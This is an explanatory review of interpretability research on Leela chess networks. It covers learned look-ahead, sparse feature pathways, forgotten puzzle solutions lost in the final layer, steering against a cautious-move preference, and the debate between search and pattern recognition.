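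The softmax compares only first moves. If a first move has two good follow-ups, or the opponent has two good replies, the network has to combine the possibilities before it produces any output. Evidence that the network compares these later moves would therefore be harder to explain by separate scoring.

Cruz found ten puzzles in which the same 1st move and reply allow two different mates on the 3rd move. In the clearest puzzle, information about both mates supports the 1st move, though L12H12 contributes fairly little. The network could produce this result by adding the two signals, without choosing the better one.

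Jenner told AXRP about an unpublished test in a few positions where two different first moves lead to mate. The network's evaluation stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of the moves but collapsed when they interfered with both, falling by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner suggested that the network computes something like a logical "or", or a maximum, over the two routes. The evaluation doesn't pass through a softmax over moves, so such a maximum would have to arise inside the network. The researchers tried this only briefly because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically.

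Simple addition could also explain the result. Suppose the log-odds of winning are −2 without a mate and each route to mate adds 5. With two routes available, the log-odds are 8, a win probability of 99.97%. Blocking one route leaves 3, or 95%, and blocking both leaves −2, or 12%. The evaluation stays high until both routes are gone, even though the network only adds. Repeating the test in log-odds would distinguish addition from a maximum, because blocking one of two equally good routes would lower the log-odds by 5 under addition but leave them unchanged under a maximum.

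### Splitting a newer network into features

Cruz tested squares and heads chosen in advance. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead look through a whole network for whatever influences a given move. They study BT4, a successor to T82 that also has 15 layers but keeps 1,024 numbers per square and has 32 heads per layer. In a sample of mate puzzles, BT4 solves 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five without search.

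A single number inside a network usually contributes to several unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore trained replacement layers that imitate each step of BT4 using a large stock of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. For the feed-forward steps they use transcoders. If x is the vector of a square that enters the step, a transcoder computes

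z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line computes 16,384 feature activations, keeps the 30 largest, and sets the rest to zero. The second line uses those 30 to approximate the step's output. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning. For example, one feature in the first layer is active exactly on the squares that hold the player's own pawns.

For the attention steps they use low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa feature works like a very small attention head that carries one number between squares instead of a whole list:

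zᵢ = Σ A(i, j) · (w · xⱼ)

where i is the square that receives information, the sum runs over all squares j, and w is a learned vector. One Lorsa feature in layer 7 is active mostly on squares that the player's bishop can reach, and it draws its information from the bishop's square.

Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responds to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for BT4's original feed-forward neurons. But the replacement layers are only approximate, explaining more than 60% of the variance in each step's output, and they are least accurate for attention in the middle layers. In T82, the 3rd move's target matters most in the middle to late layers, so the unexplained part could include information about later moves.

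### Building a pathway for a move

To find which features a move depends on, Lin and colleagues steer them, which means adding a multiple of a feature's contribution to the residual stream:

h̃ = h + α · a · W

Here a is the feature's activation, W is the direction it writes to the stream, and α is the steering factor. With α = −1, the feature's contribution disappears. They use this to build what they call a reasoning pathway:

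1. Remove each active feature in turn and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Keep the features with the most influence, 200 in the case study below and 100 for the statistics.
3. For each pair of these features in different steps, remove the earlier one and record the relative change in the later one's activation.
4. Connect the two if the change is larger than 10%.

One of their examples has the same winning line as the running example. The pathway for the knight move includes a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer helps carry this information back to g6. Jenner and colleagues found something similar in T82, using a different network and method, but this example covers only one line in one position.

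### Overlap, cohesion and coupling

To see whether BT4 treats candidate moves separately, Lin and colleagues compare the pathways of its two most likely moves. If V₁ and V₂ are the sets of 100 features, their overlap is

O = |V₁ ∩ V₂| / |V₁ ∪ V₂|

which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Roughly how many of 100 features the moves share |
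|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The other two measures concern how features affect each other. If removing feature f changes the activation of a later feature g from a to a′, the effect is

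Eff(f, g) = (a′ − a) / a

*Cohesion* is the average effect of removing a feature on later features in the same pathway. *Coupling* is the average effect on later features in the other pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. The published values are positive, so they presumably give the size of the change regardless of its direction. Removing a feature therefore greatly changes later features in the same move's pathway but hardly affects those in the rival move's pathway.

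Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel, but this doesn't establish that it compares them. Low coupling is, if anything, evidence for separate scoring, because to compare two lines, the network would need features of one to influence its rating of the other. But coupling is an average over about 10,000 pairs. If 100 pairs had an effect of 100% and the others had none, the average would be 1%, so a comparison involving a few features could easily go unnoticed.

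The overlap figures are harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues rank features by their effect on a move's probability, not its logit. When two moves have nearly all the probability, anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, so few features can support both. This could also explain why overlap is lowest in confident positions. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logits of both moves. If their probabilities are 30% and 25%, removing the feature lowers them to about 17% and 14%, so it would probably rank high for both and count as overlap. If they are 90% and 5%, removing it lowers them to 83% and 4.6%. It would then rank low for the weaker move and not count as overlap, even though it still supports both moves equally.

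The design of the policy head also separates the pathways. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the features' total influence comes from features on the move's source and target squares:

(influence on source square + influence on target square) / influence on all squares

In 1,000 positions, this ratio rose through the layers and was close to 1 in the last layer. Moves with different squares must therefore end on largely different features, regardless of how the network chose between them.

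Sandmann and colleagues found that in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct solution is still T82's choice after the last layer's attention step, and only the final feed-forward step removes it. That step processes each square separately, so it changes the choice without using information from a rival move's squares. Earlier attention steps could still have brought information about the rival line to the squares it adjusts, so this doesn't rule out comparison earlier in the network.

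### A missed mate in one

In the main case study of Lin and colleagues, White can give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mating move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to capturing the knight with a pawn. It gives 26.1% to another queen move, a capture on d7.

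BT4 does represent the elements of the mate. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowers the mate's probability to 23.4%. Subtracting twice their contribution lowers the probability to 0.7%, though this reverses the signal instead of just removing it. Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends, and is active on g7 but not h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the mate's probability fell to 9.3%.

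They trace BT4's uncertainty to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn from the board, or only the feature that detects it, makes the mate clearly the most probable move. The table shows each move's logit, with its probability in brackets.

| Move | Original position | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
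| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

Lin and colleagues suggest that BT4 overrates the pawn's defensive value. Removing the pawn feature weakens a later feature on the queen's square by 37%. That later feature is active in queen exchanges and correlates with whether the player's queen is protected, so they infer that BT4 then treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. This can be only a small part of the explanation, because directly steering against the queen-exchange feature raises the mate's probability by just 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature raises it by 62. The capture on d7 is also a queen move, yet its probability falls almost to zero when the pawn feature is removed.

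The logits given by Lin and colleagues show that the softmax alone does not explain the mate's rise in probability. Removing the pawn feature lowers the logits of both rivals, but it also raises the mate's own logit by 1.49. The moves outside the table provide a reference point, since their combined probability only falls from 9.3% to 7.9%. Relative to them, the mate becomes about 3.7 times as likely. If the rivals' logits had fallen and the mate's had stayed the same, the mate would have reached about 72% instead of 90.6%.

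This isn't evidence of comparison either. The pawn on g2 is part of the whole position, so it could affect each of the three scores separately. BT4's original preference also looks more like a sum of several considerations than a comparison of outcomes, since no outcome is better than immediate mate. But this is a single position, chosen because the network fails there, and BT4 misses only about one mate in 250.

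A better test would interfere with only one line, as Lin and colleagues did when they cut the connection from d3 to h7. If BT4 scores moves separately, hiding the mate this way should barely change the ratio of the pawn capture's probability to those of unrelated moves. The ratio could change if BT4 weighs the capture against the mate, but Lin and colleagues report only the mate's probability for this intervention.

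## Why does the network sometimes find the right move and then not play it?

BT4 represents the elements of the mate on h7 but gives another move a higher probability. T82 has a similar weakness. In forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is its top choice after at least one intermediate layer but not at the end. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, August 2025) reported this as one of several signs that the network's preferences don't develop smoothly from layer to layer. The late-2026 revision, now called *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, makes the stronger claim that look-ahead finds the solution and a learned preference for cautious moves, which it calls a safety prior, then overrides it. "Safety" here means the safety of the king and pieces.

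### Reading a move from a middle layer

These findings depend on the logit lens, a technique researchers first used on language models. It runs the output head on the vectors from a chosen layer, skipping the layers that follow. In Leela, the policy head runs on all 64 vectors.

Feeding a vector from an earlier layer into the output head is straightforward in many modern language models because each step normalises only a copy of the vector, not the residual stream. Leela normalises the stream itself after every step. By the end of the pass, each vector has gone through 30 normalisations, each of which multiplies its 768 numbers by learned factors. A vector taken after layer 10 has gone through only 22, so the policy head would receive its numbers in the wrong proportions.

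Sandmann and colleagues solve this by letting the later layers normalise the vectors without adding anything to them. They set the outputs of the later attention and feed-forward steps to zero, so each later layer does only this:

h′ = γ₁ · (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

new h = γ₂ · (h′ − mean of h′) / (standard deviation of h′)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the learned factors, one for each of the 768 numbers. The normalisation cancels the factor of 2.34 from the full equations. A normal layer also adds learned constants after each normalisation, and the researchers set these to zero in the later layers too. Keeping them would change the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and would hardly change which puzzles count as forgotten.

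Other versions of the lens train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output. Those versions would be unsuitable here because their training penalises any disagreement between a middle layer and the final output, which is what the lens is being used to find.

The lens switches off attention in later layers, so it can use only information that has already reached the move's squares. In the running example, suppose that information about the mate is still on h4 after layer 10. Later layers would bring it to g6, but the lens's reading for the knight move doesn't reflect it. The network may therefore have worked out the line even when the reading is low.

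### Strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues measured how strong each layer's choices are by entering its policy as a separate player in the tournament that gave T82 its rating of 2268.

| Phase | Layers | Elo at the start of the phase | Elo at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Input to layer 5 | 351 | 993 |
| Middle | Layers 6 to 10 | 997 | 1082 |
| Late | Layers 11 to 14 | 1117 | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, barely changes in the middle layers, and then climbs from a rating of 1117 after layer 11 to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after layer 14. The last layer adds 598 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against the policy from one layer earlier. Games on Lichess gave similar differences, between 600 and 684 points depending on the time control.

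The start of the steep rise fits the role of head L12H12. In the first version of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues suggested that the middle layers build up information on the squares of future moves, which the policy head can't use until L12H12 moves it. If so, the middle plateau appears partly because the lens can't detect this information.

The late layers also reorder the moves. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the ranking of moves in the early layers correlates negatively with the final ranking. The correlation stays low until about layer 12 and then climbs sharply. In GPT-2, an older family of language models, the same measure rises almost linearly. Because so much reordering happens late in the pass, Leela probably drops some correct moves.

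### Forgotten puzzles

The steering results below imply that T82 finds the solution but does not play it in about 450 of the 10,000 standard puzzles, or two fifths of those it fails.

To study more forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 from the Lichess database. They used the same difficulty filters as for their solved puzzles and again required Leela to find the player's later moves once it reached those positions.

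In the paper's main example, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and Stockfish finds a forced mate. This move is the top choice after every layer from 0 to 13. Its probability peaks at 88.3% after layer 12, falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and ends at 5.8%. Leela's final choice, at 37.0%, is to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black losing.

Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning that at some point in the line the player's material balance is worse than at the start. In 68.3%, Leela's final choice is a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of safe positional moves replacing forcing tactical ones.

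Neither figure is strong evidence of caution by itself. The difficulty filters favour sacrifices, which also make up much of the solved set. Most legal moves in a typical position are quiet, so a network that went wrong for any other reason would also often play a quiet move. In nearly a third of the puzzles, the move Leela prefers isn't quiet.

Some of the puzzles are also near misses. In one, the probability of a queen sacrifice falls from 57.0% after layer 13 to 36.0% in the final output, just below a pawn move at 36.1%. Across the whole set, the median probability of the solution is 26% after layer 13 and 16% in the final output.

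### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

If look-ahead had failed in these puzzles, the correct move should not have depended on the squares of later moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found much the same results as for solved puzzles.

In the patching experiment, the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves again have much larger effects than other squares. The altered position had to lower the correct move's log-odds by at least 1.0, rather than its probability from above 50% to below 10%, because the correct move starts with a low probability in forgotten puzzles.

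In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the one entry of attention head L12H12 that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's does more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 entries. In the example with the capture on f1, removing that entry lowers the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So look-ahead still supports the correct move at the end of the forward pass, but too weakly to make it the network's top choice. L12H17 and L13H3, two of the further heads identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, show a similar pattern. L11H10 and L11H13 have no visible effect.

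The probes are less accurate on forgotten puzzles (up to 79%) than on solved ones (90%). Probes on a network with random weights are also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, which suggests that the later moves in those puzzles are harder to predict from the board alone. The lower accuracy therefore may not mean that Leela represents the later move less clearly when it forgets a solution.

### Could the middle layers be right by chance?

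A puzzle can count as forgotten even if only one of the 14 intermediate layers ranks the right move first, so some puzzles will qualify by chance. If each layer's top move were chosen independently at random from 35 legal moves, at least one layer would have the solution on top in about a third of all puzzles (1 − (34/35)^14 ≈ 33%).

Layers don't pick moves at random, but their biases could also make them right by luck. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that simply favours such moves will often be right. In the example with the capture on f1, the queen's four possible captures together have 98% of the probability after layer 0, and the correct one leads with 46%. The other three simply lose the queen. A preference for captures by the queen explains these probabilities better than look-ahead does.

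After layer 12, however, the network gives the correct capture 88% and the other three about 6% between them. L12H12 is in this same layer.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether such late readings depend on look-ahead. They took the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranks first after layer 13, using one fixed layer to avoid the problem of choosing among many. In 2,068 of these puzzles, patching had also shown look-ahead. They then removed entries from attention heads and read the policy after layer 13 again.

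| What they removed | Correct move loses first place | Its log-odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12's entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All the other 4,095 entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Only the strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| The look-ahead entries in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

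The correct move often has only a narrow lead at this point, with a median probability of 39%, so even the control interventions sometimes drop it from first place. Removing the look-ahead entries does so several times as often. L13H3 also seems to partly back up L12H12, since removing both entries has a larger effect. Across all 3,781 puzzles, including those where patching did not show look-ahead, removing both entries still dropped the correct move from first place in 32.2% of puzzles, compared with 8.4% for the control.

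This is good evidence that many late solutions aren't luck. Sandmann and colleagues treat the percentages as lower bounds, since information can also reach the 1st move's square by other routes. The test is less informative about the other 4,867 forgotten puzzles (56% of the set), where the correct move had already lost first place by layer 13. If the move ranked first only before layer 12, that ranking can't have depended on L12H12. In some of these puzzles, an early layer may have ranked the right capture first for the wrong reason.

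### What the value head adds

Results from the value head weaken the claim that Leela has solved a forgotten puzzle and just doesn't play the solution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on both the puzzle position and the position after the correct move.

| Puzzles | Win probability in the puzzle position | Win probability after the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
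| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela rates the position as good once the correct move has been played. One move earlier, though, it rates a loss as more likely than a win. In the example with the capture on f1, it estimates Black's winning chances at 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimate with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that follow:

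V(s) = Σ p(m) · V(after m)

where p(m) is the probability of playing move *m* in position *s*. With the policy head's own probabilities, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning on average, close to the value head's 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the correct move, which has a mean probability of 16.9%. The two heads are thus consistent. The position looks poor because the policy would usually play something else.

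But the value head learned from games in which the engine searched before every move, and search nearly always finds these solutions, as the next experiments show. A value head that accurately predicted such games would rate most of the puzzle positions as winning. Its low estimate suggests that the network not only rates the right move too low, but also doesn't clearly represent the position as won in its final activations. The final layer could have removed this information along with the move. Applying the value head to the activations after layer 13 would help show whether the information was present before the final layer.

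### Measuring a preference for caution

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that still judged positions with formulas written by people. One term scores king safety, based on things like the pawns sheltering the king and the enemy pieces attacking squares near it. Another scores threats, such as attacks on undefended pieces. If c(s) is the value of such a term in position *s*, a move *m* that leads to *s′* changes it by

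Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s)

A layer's *concept preference* is the average change over all legal moves, weighted by the probabilities that the logit lens gives for that layer:

Δc(layer) = Σ p(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 10 points and a quiet move raises it by 30. If a layer gives the sacrifice 70% and the quiet move 30%, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 30 = 2. If a later layer gives them 20% and 80%, its preference is 22.

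Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers put more weight on attacking moves, which expose the opponent's king or create threats. The late layers give increasing weight to moves that protect the player's own king or reduce the opponent's threats. All four kinds of move end up with similar weight.

The network shifts towards cautious moves mostly from layer 11 onwards, which fits the idea that caution replaces tactical solutions. But the policy's rating doubles over the same layers. Weak players often attack without noticing what the opponent threatens, so paying more attention to safety may be part of playing better. The measurements also come from ordinary positions, where the cautious move is often right.

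### Steering against caution

A causal test has to change the preference and see whether the forgotten solutions return. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues computed the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the final policy's concept preference fastest. They averaged this gradient over all squares in 10,000 positions from computer games, which gives one vector of 768 numbers:

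v = mean gradient / length of the mean gradient

They then added a multiple of it to every square's vector:

h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative one weakens it. With α = −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a substantial change.

The best result came from weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats after layer 13, just before the final layer. This raised the share of standard puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose how much to weaken this preference using a random half of the 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half, so that the choice wouldn't suit the test puzzles by luck. They repeated this for 200 random splits. When they also chose the concept and layer this way, they got the same combination in 180 splits and a safety-related concept in all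 200.

With α fixed at −0.5, T82 solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The gains included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the standard set. With the same setting, T82 also solved 71.7% of the 8,595 puzzles that remained in the larger forgotten set after 53 puzzles appearing in both sets were removed. The larger set was not used to choose the concept, layer or strength.

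As a control, Sandmann and colleagues steered with 50 random directions, choosing the strength for each in the same way. Steering with the safety-related concepts worked substantially better. Steering towards the player's own threats or the vulnerability of the opponent's king also reached at least 91.8% at the best layer. Weakening the preference for the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers and reached at most 90.9%.

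### How far this shows that caution is the cause

The steering vector is the same on every square and in every puzzle, so it can't contain the solution to any particular puzzle. When steering makes Leela choose the correct sacrifice, the information that distinguishes it from other sacrifices must come from the network. Since the vector is added after layer 13, the network must still have that information at that point in most forgotten puzzles. This supports the claim that the network had computed something useful but didn't use it to choose its move.

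Improvement from pushing the network towards forcing moves is weaker evidence that caution caused the failure, because nearly every puzzle in the set has a forcing solution and any such push should help. Someone who overlooks sacrifices for any reason, including poor calculation, would solve more puzzles after hearing that each one probably contains a sacrifice, so their improvement wouldn't show that they had been too cautious.

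The same intervention also solved about 240 of the puzzles that no layer had solved (34.4%), so the steering must have done more than undo a late reversal. Caution might have kept the solutions to these puzzles in second place at every layer, but a general push towards forcing moves would explain the result equally well.

Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that a concept might work only because it marks certain kinds of move, such as captures and checks. They measured how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates in a position. Concepts that separate them better tend to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related concepts work better than expected from this relation, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation among the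 other 27 concepts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, works only slightly better than expected.

So the kind of move probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The comparison is indirect, because it relies on a straight line fitted to 27 concepts. Steering directly towards captures and checks, without reference to safety, would be a better control. If that recovered as many forgotten puzzles, there would be little reason to single out caution.

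Steering in an early layer gives the paper's account some further support. With the preference for exposing the opponent's king strengthened after layer 2, the network solves 92.1% of the standard puzzles, though it fails 186 that T82 had solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the correct move's probability stays close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appears only in the final layer. The steering therefore seems mostly to change how the final layer uses the solution, rather than to help Leela find it.

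That suggests these solutions are lost in the final layer, but it doesn't explain why. A simpler explanation is that the final layer improves the choice of move overall but sometimes makes mistakes. In the solved set, the policy after layer 13 ranks a wrong move first in 23.3% of puzzles, so the final layer corrects about 5,500 choices there. In the forgotten set, it replaces the right move with a wrong one in 3,781 puzzles. This explanation would account for both numbers. The steering results suggest that the errors tend towards caution, at least in positions where a forcing move wins. Sandmann and colleagues call safety priors "a primary cause" but acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements them.

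Steering is also not a general improvement to Leela's chess. Puzzles reward forcing play far more often than ordinary positions do, so the gain of 3.8 percentage points doesn't measure how much the same change would hurt Leela's play in a normal game.

### Did training teach the network to avoid these moves?

The policy head learned to match the results of a search. If the search neglected these sacrifices, training would have taught the policy head to give the correct move a low probability. To test whether it did, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on each puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

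On forgotten puzzles, the resulting target gives the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average, and the correct move has the most visits in 99.4% of these puzzles. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of solved ones, the policy after layer 13 has a lower training loss against the target than the final policy does. So the final layer usually brings the policy closer to its target, but in most forgotten puzzles it moves the policy further away.

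T82 itself guided these searches, whereas an earlier Leela model guided the ones it learned from. The original targets might therefore have been somewhat less accurate, but 93.1% is high enough that the objective still doesn't seem to be at fault in these positions.

These exact positions probably never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned a preference that works well in the positions it saw, and applies it where it doesn't fit. This is plausible for any network of limited size, since giving up a queen is nearly always a blunder. But the experiment would give the same result if the network had learned some other imperfect rule.

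### What search does about it

In normal use, the engine recovers nearly all the forgotten solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran it with its default settings and the same value head, once with the usual policy and once with the policy read after layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move.

| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten, final policy | Forgotten, layer 13 policy | Solved, final policy | Solved, layer 13 policy |
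|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

When the search is limited to one position, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the final policy scores 0% on forgotten puzzles and 100% on solved ones by definition. With more positions, the search usually finds the correct move despite its low prior, because the value head rates the resulting position highly. The training search fails to find the solution in a few puzzles, usually because the value head rates the position after the correct move as losing.

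The final layer makes the search slower to find these solutions. When the search examines eight positions, the layer 13 policy solves about 1,900 more of the forgotten puzzles than the final policy does, and only about 330 fewer of the solved ones. The comparison covers only tactical puzzles that at least one layer solves, so it doesn't show that the layer 13 policy is better for the engine. In whole games without search, the layer 13 policy is about 600 Elo weaker than the final policy.

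### Other Leela networks

Sandmann and colleagues applied the same lens to four more Leela networks from several training generations, which have 10 or 15 layers and represent each square with between 256 and 768 numbers. All four, and the version of T82 that ignores the board history, rank the correct move first at an earlier layer but not at the end on some of the 10,000 standard puzzles.

Forgetting isn't unique to T82. But some forgetting would appear in any network whose layers disagree, because each extra layer is another chance to guess the right move. The steering experiments and the tests that separate look-ahead from lucky guesses have so far covered only T82, so it is unknown whether the other networks lose their solutions for the same reason.

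## Is this search or pattern recognition?

A chess player who has seen a forced mate plays it, but Leela's network often doesn't play a mate that some of its layers seem to have found. Sandmann and colleagues report that 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, where the mate comes on the third move, counting both sides' moves. The engine's search scores a checkmate as a certain win, but in the network the mate is only one influence on the choice of move. The network may have calculated the mate, or it may only have recognised a position where a certain sacrifice tends to work.

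### The positions in the dispute

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of moves, though they say they don't understand the exact algorithm well. Nobody in the dispute claims that it runs a small copy of the engine's tree search. In Filan's AXRP interview, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said the team inferred look-ahead from the sizes of the interventions' effects. Some interventions do far more damage than others, and the team could think of no explanation except that the network considers future moves. He added that it is hard to be sure there isn't another explanation.

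In a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, Jenner went a little further than the paper and wrote that he strongly suspects Leela sometimes compares several lines. One argument for this is that working out a line is of little use to a network unless it compares the result with something. But Jenner also described how the network could look ahead without searching. It could follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe without working out where it leads.

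In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz reports evidence that the network considers more than one line, and presents the specialised attention heads as a challenge to the view that transformers only memorise patterns. But Cruz also lists as a limitation that the work can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and describes the way L12H12 treats later moves as "general pattern-matching mechanisms across time".

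The main sceptic, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer p.b., argues in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that all of Jenner and colleagues' evidence is consistent with a network that has learned to recognise multi-move patterns.

### What a multi-move pattern would be

The idea first came up in the comments on Jenner's post, where p.b. applied it to the running example. The network first learns that knight to g6 is often right when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At this stage it also plays the knight to g6 in some positions where the move fails. With more training, it learns the exceptions. A black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and a black knight on g2 guards h4. Eventually the network plays the sacrifice almost only when it works, but it has had to learn each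 exception from examples.

A network that recognizes multi-move patterns would need information about whether h4 is available to the rook, so patching h4 would hurt its choice of move. For this reason, p.b. argues that the paper's methods can't distinguish such patterns from look-ahead, even in principle. Both need the same information and differ only in how the network obtained it.

p.b. uses "look-ahead" to mean a general procedure that predicts a move, predicts the reply and assesses the resulting position. If no training position had contained the bishop's block on h6, a network with this procedure could still find it by combining what it had learned about bishop moves and blocking checks, but a network that relied on patterns would miss it.

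This standard is stricter than Jenner and colleagues' definition of look-ahead. A detailed multi-move pattern might well meet their definition, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. The substantive question is how far the network's ability extends to combinations it has never seen.

A member of Jenner's team replied that this is a matter of degree. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might learn a pattern that covers only that square, all rook mates on the h-file, all rook mates, mates by bishops as well, or even a rook trapping a queen. It might also learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned when the king is on h8, which would cover captures on g6 by pieces other than a knight. The team member placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range. p.b. agreed that there may be no sharp boundary, but maintained that a network clearly at the pattern-recognition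 end could still produce every result in the paper.

That is probably true of the patching result alone. But the two accounts do make different predictions about how much the network reuses the same machinery, and about how it behaves in unusual positions:

| Observation | If Leela has learned many separate patterns | If Leela has learned a general way of looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The 3rd move's target square matters | Yes | Yes |
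| The same heads serve many kinds of position and later moves | No particular reason to expect it | Yes |
| The effects depend on the type of tactic | Yes | Only weakly |
| The value head recognises a win when the policy head finds the winning line | Not always | Usually |
| The ability extends to combinations absent from training | Poorly | Well |

The attention heads are the best evidence for the right-hand column. In the same exchange, Jenner's team cited them as signs of a mechanism shared by a broad range of positions, and considered the probe more debatable evidence of it. If Leela had stored the knight sacrifice on g6 and a queen sacrifice on the other side of the board as unrelated patterns, there would be no obvious reason for both to depend on L12H12.

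### A threat that is already visible

A more specific alternative can explain some of this reuse. The 3rd move is often legal from the start, like the rook's move to h4 in the running example. The network could mark h4 as a square where a rook would be dangerous, without representing any move after the current one. It could also have learned that a sacrifice next to the king tends to work when such a square is available.

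This would account for much of the evidence. Patching h4 would remove the mark, L12H12 would carry the mark to g6, and a probe could usually find the third move's target by detecting the marked square. One head could work in thousands of positions because it would always connect an offered piece with a threatened square.

The explanation also fits the weak effect of patching the 3rd move's target in puzzles of type 122, where the player captures a piece that has just moved. At the start of the puzzle, that piece hasn't reached the square yet, so there is nothing there to threaten. The same applies to the 5th move in puzzles of type 11233, where the effect is also very small.

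The dependence on checkmate also fits pattern recognition, since threats against a king are the easiest to recognise. A general procedure for following moves should work much the same way whether the line ends in mate or wins a queen. But Jenner expects that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of heuristics. The dependence on checkmate therefore counts against the general algorithm that p.b. has in mind, but much less against the paper's weaker claim.

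The simplest version of the visible-threat explanation, though, doesn't work even for the running example. At the start, Black's pawn on h7 stands between h4 and the king, so a rook on h4 wouldn't give check until the pawn captures on g6 and opens the file. To treat h4 as decisive, the network has to account for a change that hasn't happened yet. It could do so because it has learned the whole arrangement as a pattern, including the pawn that will have to leave. But such a pattern already includes a future position, so it is not very different from a short look-ahead.

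The ablation of piece-movement heads also counts against the simplest form of the pattern-recognition explanation. To mark h4 as dangerous, the network mainly needs information to flow *into* h4 from the king's square and the rest of the file. The ablation cuts information flowing *out* of h4 through rook heads, and it usually does great damage. This suggests that other squares use h4's information about the piece's arrival, as they would if the network were working out the consequences of that move. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the ablation also hides basic facts about h4 from other squares. In some puzzles, it may also block the route from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, if the two squares lie on a line along which the piece can move.

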